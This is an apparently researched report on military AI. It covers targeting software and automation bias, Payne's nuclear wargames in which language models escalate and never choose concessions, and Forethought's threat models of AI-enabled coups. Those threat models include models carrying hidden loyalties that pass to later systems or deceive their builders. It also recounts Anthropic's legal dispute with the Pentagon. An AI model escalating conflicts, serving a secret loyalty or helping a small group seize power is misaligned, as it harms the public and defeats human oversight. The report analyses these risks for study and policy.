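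If the quick check catches 10 of the 100 errors, 90 people who are not fighters stay on the list. If each strike also kills two bystanders, 1,000 strikes would kill 2,000 bystanders, and the software's precision would still be 90%.

A more accurate system can do more harm overall if it produces more names. Suppose analysts working without AI produce 100 names, of which 85 are correct, while the software produces 1,000 in the same period, of which 900 are correct. The software is more precise, but it makes 100 mistakes and the analysts make 15. Precision may also fall as the list grows. Once an army has attacked the clearest suspects, it has to stop or accept weaker evidence. If only 70% of the next 1,000 names are correct, another 300 people are on the list by mistake.

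The 90% figure may be wrong. Checking it means establishing who the flagged people were, which is difficult in a war zone, especially after a strike. If officers record everyone they hit as a fighter, the software will seem to improve.

People also tend to defer to machines, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults rather than trained officers, but a force that introduces AI quickly will have many people who know only a little about it.

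The officer's incentives may add to the problem. An officer who approved every name would be right nine times in ten, so the officer could stop checking and notice nothing wrong for a long time. Rejecting a name is riskier for the officer than approving it, because if the man later kills someone, people will ask why the officer overruled the computer.

An army could test whether the officers who approve targets are paying attention. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they watch. An army could similarly add known false targets to the approval queue and count how many the officers reject, with safeguards to ensure that no one attacks the false targets. An officer who approves most of them is not an effective check on errors. Without such tests, having an officer approve each target shows little about how many errors the officer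 catches.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when the models make the decisions themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

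Payne, of King's College London, then ran a longer test in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources, the fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

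On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action that could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 options, presented as descriptions without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

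The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but signalling includes alerts and posturing in which nobody fires a weapon. The models' frequent use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons is more worrying. All-out war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2's 14% rate of all-out war comes from two games in which the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice.

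GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. With deadlines, its win rate rose from zero to 75%, partly because its opponents had learned to predict restraint. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

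These games are limited evidence of how AI models would behave in a real war. The games had winners and losers, and a model that treats a crisis as a contest may escalate because it expects that to help it win. The models may well have recognised the exercise as fiction. The prompts also gave one of the two powers a leader who was inclined to take risks. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often a rare event such as all-out war would happen, and all three developers have since released newer models.

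The results of Payne's games are more useful as a warning about advice, because a military staff is much more likely to ask a model for options than to put it in charge of missiles. If models tend to overlook concessions, a commander may receive a list of options that leaves out the one that would end the crisis. The games do not show that this would happen, since a model may behave differently when advising a staff than when playing a leader, but an armed force could test for it with little effort before relying on such a system.

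### What national security practitioners think

Few surveys ask people who work in national security about AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 47% had experience in the Defense Department, according to the institute's summary of the same name.

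Respondents ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk. They saw the largest military opportunities in cyber defence and decision support, but decision support could add to that risk.

Respondents agreed most strongly about nuclear weapons. 96% said a human must make any decision to use them, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. Smaller majorities supported bans on autonomous military action (70%), autonomous escalation (65%) and lethal autonomy without human authorisation (56%). The 56% is surprisingly low beside the 70%, since a weapon that kills without authorisation would seem to be a clear case of autonomous military action. Differences in wording may explain the gap, or some respondents may have been thinking of defences that must react faster than a person can.

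On nuclear command, the respondents worried more about mistakes than about deliberate attacks. The two risks they named most often, at 62% each, were automation bias under time pressure and wrong or ambiguous warnings from AI.

Their median forecast was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they found acceptable. That includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit, so the share who think the risk is too high may be smaller.

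The sample is small, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may care about AI more than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, supported the project. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the typical officer, but it does show that many people with long government careers share the public's worries. That makes it harder to dismiss those worries as ignorance of how armed forces work.

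### What American policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

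The directive does not ban such weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can arguably do that by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each target. For some kinds of autonomous weapon, senior officials must carry out two extra reviews, one before development formally begins and one before troops use the weapon.

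War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons, corrects several common beliefs about the directive. In particular, the directive does not require a "human in the loop" for each use of force. The former official thinks this misunderstanding holds back useful weapons. The Pentagon has assured Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions. If that is true, it describes current practice, which the department could change without breaking the directive.

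The definition leaves a large gap. It excludes software that finds and ranks thousands of targets if an officer presses a button for each one, even if the officer takes only 20 seconds. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Outsiders also struggle to judge how well the reviews work because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies them or to which weapons.

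On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum tells agencies to speed up their use of AI, while keeping commanders accountable for obeying the law and protecting Americans' civil liberties. It also calls the military one of "the most trusted institutions in American life". Americans may trust the military in general, but no recent survey shows that they trust its use of AI.

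In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. A bad target list or a false warning from an AI could still mislead the human who makes the launch decision.

The best evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's October review of 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects. The auditors surveyed one official from each project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo, and three did not know whether anyone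 would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together and push the services to buy cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November with the timetable, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October.

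Accounts differ on how much Congress can control this. Vincent reports that a new command of this type must be authorised by law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate would have to confirm the commander in any case. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

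Putting autonomous weapons under a single command could make them safer, because one officer would be accountable for them and the services could share what they learn from failures. However, a Senate bill for a similar command would also give it authority over operational testing. Its commander would be responsible both for getting weapons to troops quickly and for deciding whether they work well enough. Even an honest officer in that position would find it hard to fail a popular weapon.

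### The talks in Geneva

International rules are further off. After a week of talks in Geneva, diplomats agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which could be legally binding or optional. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to start negotiating a rule book, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, and Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda.

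The agreement is real progress only if it leads to a text that the main military powers accept, and so far they have shown little interest in binding limits. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute worries that the weapons will spread in the meantime, because criminals and armed groups can buy or build some of them far more easily than nuclear weapons.

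The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, wants a binding treaty. One of its legal advisers, Georgia Hinds, told WUWM that a commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force because "you cannot hold a machine accountable". In practice, it may be hard to punish a commander for an unforeseeable error in software the commander could not inspect.

### The case for trusting armed forces

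Defenders of the military can point out that it has more experience than any AI company with controlling dangerous technology, and that its safeguards for decisions about killing have no equivalent at AI companies. Service members train for years and follow written rules on when they may use force. Lawyers advise on targets. Each order comes from an identifiable person, and a soldier who breaks the law can face a court martial.

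AI could also help a careful army spare civilians. It can compare sources that no analyst would have time to read and flag that a supposed barracks appears on a map as a clinic. Human analysts make deadly mistakes when they are tired or frightened, and banning AI would not prevent those mistakes. This argument for military AI is stronger when an army uses the extra accuracy to make the same number of strikes more carefully than when it uses the extra speed to make more strikes.

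The weak point in the case for trusting armed forces with AI is that they exist to carry out orders. Discipline makes soldiers follow careful rules, but also looser ones if their leaders change course. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officers who disagree can object, but are expected to obey any lawful order.

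Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but that duty protects people only if someone sees enough of the operation to recognise the crime. An analyst who approves targets one name at a time may never learn that the whole list depends on a bad assumption. As software takes over more of the work, fewer people will be able to refuse, and a model will refuse only if its developer has trained it to. Having fewer people who can refuse would matter even more if the orders were to seize power at home.

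## How a small group could seize power with AI

Anyone who has taken over a country has needed help from many other people, and some of those people have refused. AI may be able to do much of what those people were needed for. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human cooperation. Nobody has staged one, so the case for worrying about it rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make that case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson and Hadshar work.

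### Why plotters have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office dismantles the limits on their power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely seen as authoritarian by 2020.

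Some of the people a plotter needs will refuse. Soldiers have often disobeyed orders to join coups. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned the following August.

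AI could take over these people's jobs. Forethought considers AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Progress towards this is uneven. AI has already found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but no army has replaced its infantry with robots. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson recalled a Reddit experiment in which AI posed as human commenters and ranked near the top for persuasiveness. He expected skill at political strategy to come later, because models get much slower and messier feedback from real politics than from coding.

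A leader who can use AI to run an army or a ministry no longer has to persuade soldiers or officials, who could otherwise check the leader's power by refusing orders. That check disappears only if the AI obeys. Developers can train models to refuse to help with power grabs, so whether a check remains would depend on how they train the AI.

### The chance that nobody refuses

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose a plot needs n people, a single refusal would ruin it, and each person refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 1%.

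| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A plotter would benefit from replacing even some of the people a plot needs with AI. If each person independently has a 99% chance of obeying, the chance that 1,000 people all obey is about 1 in 23,000. Automating nine-tenths of the jobs would leave 100 people, and the chance that they all obey is better than 1 in 3.

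The assumption that a single refusal makes a plot fail is reasonable for a secret plot, which one whistleblower can expose, but much less so for an order given openly. If a plot needs 1,000 people, of whom ten refuse on average, and it can survive 20 refusals, its chance of getting enough cooperation is above 99%.

People also influence each other's decisions about whether to support a coup. Davidson told AXRP that he found the account of military coups in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* fairly compelling. In Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side, so each one acts on what he expects the rest to do. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Another tactic is to gather the top generals, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each general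 takes the others' silence as agreement. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest would prefer the old government.

This can greatly change the result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the plotters convince everyone the coup has succeeded, in which case nobody refuses. Otherwise, each person independently refuses with probability 1.25%. The average chance of refusal is still 1%, but the chance that all 1,000 people obey is now about 20%, more than 4,000 times higher than if all refusals were independent. A few public refusals may also work against the plotters by persuading others that the coup is failing. Needing many people to cooperate therefore protects a country less reliably than the formula suggests, and how well it works depends heavily on whether those people can find out what the others think.

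Copies of one AI model are likely to act far less independently than soldiers. If there is a 1% chance that a model's training makes it refuse a certain order, and all its copies behave alike, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 copies all obey. But if the developer has reliably trained the model to refuse, none of them will help. AI could be a stronger check on a power grab than people are, or no check at all, depending on decisions a small team may make years earlier.

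### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could raise the risk of a coup. The simplest is for an institution to use AI that openly puts its leader's orders first. In one scenario, an army facing a rival power hurries to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then obey some illegal orders.

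Better drafting would help, but designers may not know what to write. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law is. An AI system may also know less about the situation than a soldier would, and a commander could give it false information. Since heads of state have real authority over their armed forces, an AI system that always obeys them could seem normal until it receives an illegal order.

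AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks company executives are the people most likely to arrange this, though officials or foreign governments might try. If the compromised AI helped build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking and less access to the model.

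The remaining danger is that a few people have the strongest AI systems to themselves. They could use these systems to design weapons, break into military computers or outmanoeuvre political opponents who have nothing comparable. The months when only a company's staff can use a new model would matter much more if progress sped up. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone produces three years of progress at recent rates. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead would be about as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from three years earlier. The 40% figure is one researcher's forecast, and nobody can test it yet.

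These risks can reinforce one another. A president with sole access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient AI systems into the army and which existing systems would go along with a coup.

### Who could do it

Heads of government, military officers and company leaders would start from very different positions.

| | Head of government | Military officers | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
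| Force | Commands the armed forces, but soldiers may refuse illegal orders | Command units directly | Have none, and would have to build, buy or hijack it |
| Legitimacy | Can claim an election victory and legal authority | Have authority over troops but no right to govern | Have no public authority |
| Model weights | Must usually buy or compel access | May run delivered models but seldom control their training | Control the weights and the training |
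| Secrecy | Can do much of it openly | Need it until the day of the coup | Need it for years, but control the records |

A head of government could start most easily, because many of the necessary steps look like ordinary government. Military equipment has never been built to check whether an order is legal, so a president could argue that drones should just obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, which limits the president's control over the military, but he was not confident that the text rules it out. Once the drones were in service, the president might rarely need to use force, because protesters would know that drones could clear the streets without any soldier's agreement, and the president could use software to replace officials who objected.

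Such a leader mainly lacks the technology. A government that buys its AI can specify how the system should behave, but the developer may refuse to supply it on those terms, as Anthropic did over its two limits. The government could then turn to a more willing company or use the law to force the first one to cooperate. Using several suppliers protects against a hidden loyalty in one company's product, but does little against a president who openly demands obedience from all of them.

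Officers command troops and know how to use them. But military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, largely because soldiers there are loyal to the law and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An officer who controlled enough autonomous weapons would have fewer people to convince. Davidson thinks the staff who buy and set up the software could have more influence than battlefield commanders over whom the weapons obey. Officers who seized power would still have to govern. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society had turned against it. A regime that could replace uncooperative officials and workers with AI would be under less pressure to give up power.

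Leaders of AI companies have the best AI but no army. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup, and he gave two reasons: soldiers operate the weapons, and armies buy from several firms. Autonomous weapons would weaken the first obstacle, and the second would disappear if one developer's AI designed or ran all the weapons. Voting rules such as Anthropic's are not enough to prevent a coup by company leaders, because they determine who controls the board, not who gives instructions to an unreleased model.

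A coup by a company would be technically much harder than one by a president. Any hidden loyalty in its AI would have to survive tests by employees, customers and the armed forces, perhaps for years, and a new testing method could expose it at any time. Armies also use hundreds of specialised systems, and a chatbot's developer would not automatically control the software in a drone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models, describes an easier path to power, in which a government comes to depend on one company's AI for critical strategic work. This would give the company great influence even if nobody had planned it.

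Plotters would also have to trust their own AI. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, argued that an executive who can build a system that deceives everyone else should worry that it is deceiving the executive too. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders and might be confident in the results. He accepted that companies worried about this would be slower to put their AI into the armed forces, which would make a coup harder. This protection would therefore be weakest against a leader who is overconfident about the technology.

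### Amodei's ranking

Anthropic's Dario Amodei ranked the actors he feared most in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026. He considered who has the most access to AI, who already has the most political power and who has a record of repression. In descending order of concern, his list was:

1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies with competitive AI
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres
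4. AI companies.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include AI companies on the list. He included them because they control data centres, train the best models, know the most about using those models and may influence many millions of users. He put them last mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious.

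Amodei has a stake in this ranking. His company competes with Chinese developers, sells to the American government and belongs to the group he ranked last. His essay also calls for a ban on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of his rivals. These interests don't make the ranking wrong, and a purely self-serving list would have left companies out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings.

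The list is also not a forecast of who will stage a coup. The Chinese Communist Party already rules China, so the danger there is that AI makes its rule permanent or gives it power over other countries. Davidson, who does not run an AI company, was also very worried about China and Russia, because their leaders have already removed many of the limits on their power. He was less sure whether a president or a company was the greater danger in a democracy.

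### Robots, rivals and slow adoption

Many people will object that a coup needs physical force, which AI cannot supply by thinking alone. Someone has to guard the parliament, and factories take time to build. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots need major technical advances before they can match people at every task.

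In reply, Forethought notes that plotters have sometimes won with a few battalions because the other forces stayed out of it. Plotters might also hack military machines that someone else paid for. Davidson thinks a loyal 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The lack of robots is a good reason to doubt that a company could seize a country soon. It offers less protection against a head of government, who already has police and soldiers and could use AI first to replace reluctant officials.

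Another objection is that other people will have powerful AI too. Courts, journalists, opposition parties and competing companies could use it to spot a plot and organise against it. Some evidence suggests that the technology is spreading. By Forethought's count, four groups trained models at close to the highest cost of the time between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three each year, which helps those who are behind. OpenAI and Anthropic also found cryptographic weaknesses independently, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field.

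However, rivals might not stay close. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead can grow even if every developer follows the same path. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability starts doubling every month, the same six-month lead soon becomes a 64-fold advantage. Whether AI research will speed up this much is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

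Good AI held by other groups may also do little to stop someone with legal authority. An opposition party can use its model to explain why an order is unlawful, but it cannot install that model in the army's drones. Rival systems are therefore a better defence against a company with a secret advantage than against a president who openly controls the army's equipment.

Slow adoption could give people more time to respond. Armies and ministries often take years to replace old systems, and the public might object long before AI had replaced every soldier and clerk. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, adds that most people who now hold power would lose it in such a takeover, so they have strong reason to resist. It also considers that AI may never become capable enough, or that AI research may not speed up much once AI does it.

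But a war or another emergency could make governments rush to adopt AI. 80,000 Hours worries that secrecy and fast progress would leave most people unable to follow events, and people can't resist what they don't know about. Their power to block a takeover by refusing to help also weakens well before automation is complete, as the refusal calculation shows. Slow adoption is most useful if legislators use the time to decide whom the new systems must obey.

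### Losing influence without a coup

Some researchers think that focusing on coups misses a more important danger, the public gradually losing its influence without anyone breaking the law. Besides elections, governments now have practical reasons to care what their people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two that involve the police and the army. If a government badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. It also has to fear mass protest. Automated forces would remove the first reason, and AI that predicts and breaks up unrest would weaken the second. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition and protest suggests that the second effect has begun on a small scale.

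Governments also need healthy, educated workers to pay taxes, and those workers can strike. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI did most of the work and a few companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please those companies than to please voters. People might also rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the firms that made them, and so fail to notice what they were losing.

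Elections could continue even as a small group seized power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States where candidates compete by offering voters material benefits, and people are content because they are getting richer. In this scenario, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes.

This kind of loss could come from thousands of separate decisions that each made sense at the time, without a plot, hidden loyalty or a robot army. Some version of it therefore seems more likely than a coup. There would also be no single moment when soldiers or judges knew they had to refuse.

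Those who worry more about coups can reply that a gradual loss is easier to reverse. As long as courts and elections still work, voters can tax the companies, break them up or restrict what the government buys. Someone who has seized power with an automated army can abolish elections. That is a good reason to consider a coup worse, even if it is less likely. But a gradual loss is only easier to reverse if voters notice it in time and officials still have to listen to them.

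Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which of the two dangers matters more. The dangers are closely connected, because a public that had already lost its bargaining power would find it harder to resist a coup, and a leader who seized power could replace the remaining workers and officials with AI much faster than companies would have.

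## Who sets the limits when the military buys AI

Congress has passed few laws on what the armed forces may do with AI, so many of the limits have come from the companies that sell it. The companies loosened those limits as they took on more military work. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, and the courts had to consider how far a government can go to punish a supplier for refusing its terms.

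### How company policies loosened

In June 2018, shortly after its staff protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It deleted those promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague wrote at the time that democracies should lead AI development and companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

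OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow work it approved of, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Pentagon security officials vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two limits it later fought over were in force throughout this period, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not seen them as a security risk.

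A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, and the Google employees whose protest led to the 2018 promises had no way to enforce them. A limit in a contract is harder to remove because both sides have to agree to the change. But a customer as large as the Pentagon can demand new terms and threaten to leave.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

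Dario Amodei argued about the limits by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, from December to March. On weapons, Amodei mainly argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do, and the company also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The objection based on values would remain even if better models removed the one about reliability.

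Michael's most concrete complaint was about exceptions to the limits. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could hardly wait for a supplier to answer during an attack. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such control beyond its usage policy.

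Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department imposed any penalty, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats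 were hard to reconcile, because together they treated the company as both too dangerous to use and essential.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

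Hegseth signed formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, under two different laws, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and the company told the court that the full penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic says the designation did cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News. The company survived comfortably, partly because a judge blocked most of the penalties within a month. When its shares began trading in November, the market valued it at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller company might have failed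 before it could get to court.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts. It challenged one designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the rest of the penalties before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the penalties challenged in her court. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, then asked it to pause the case until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the other designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its contracts while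 other agencies were free to use it.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the limits of Hegseth's legal powers. Any one of these grounds would have justified the result, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She made the injunction permanent and refused the government's request for a short delay.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for them. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the penalties even without the speech. It argued that the real reason was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet.

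Lin rejected this. The two limits had been in force for two years without anyone in the department calling them a supply-chain risk, and that phrase first appeared after the dispute became public. The timing alone is weak evidence, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was also his refusal of the terms. Michael's memo is stronger evidence, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

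Lin also pointed out that the government kept working with the company it had called a threat. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The government could reasonably want help finding software flaws while keeping Claude away from weapons, so this point weakens the government's case less than Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal.

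Lin found that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before penalising it, because there was no emergency. The rest of her ruling depended on the wording of the statute, and the two laws are worded differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or action to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
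| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes, as Lin read it | No, as the D.C. Circuit majority read it |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

Section 3252 targets covert attacks on military systems. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about malicious code and counterfeit parts, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to decide that no gentler measure would work and to tell Congress why, but his letters to Congress discussed no alternatives. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do that.

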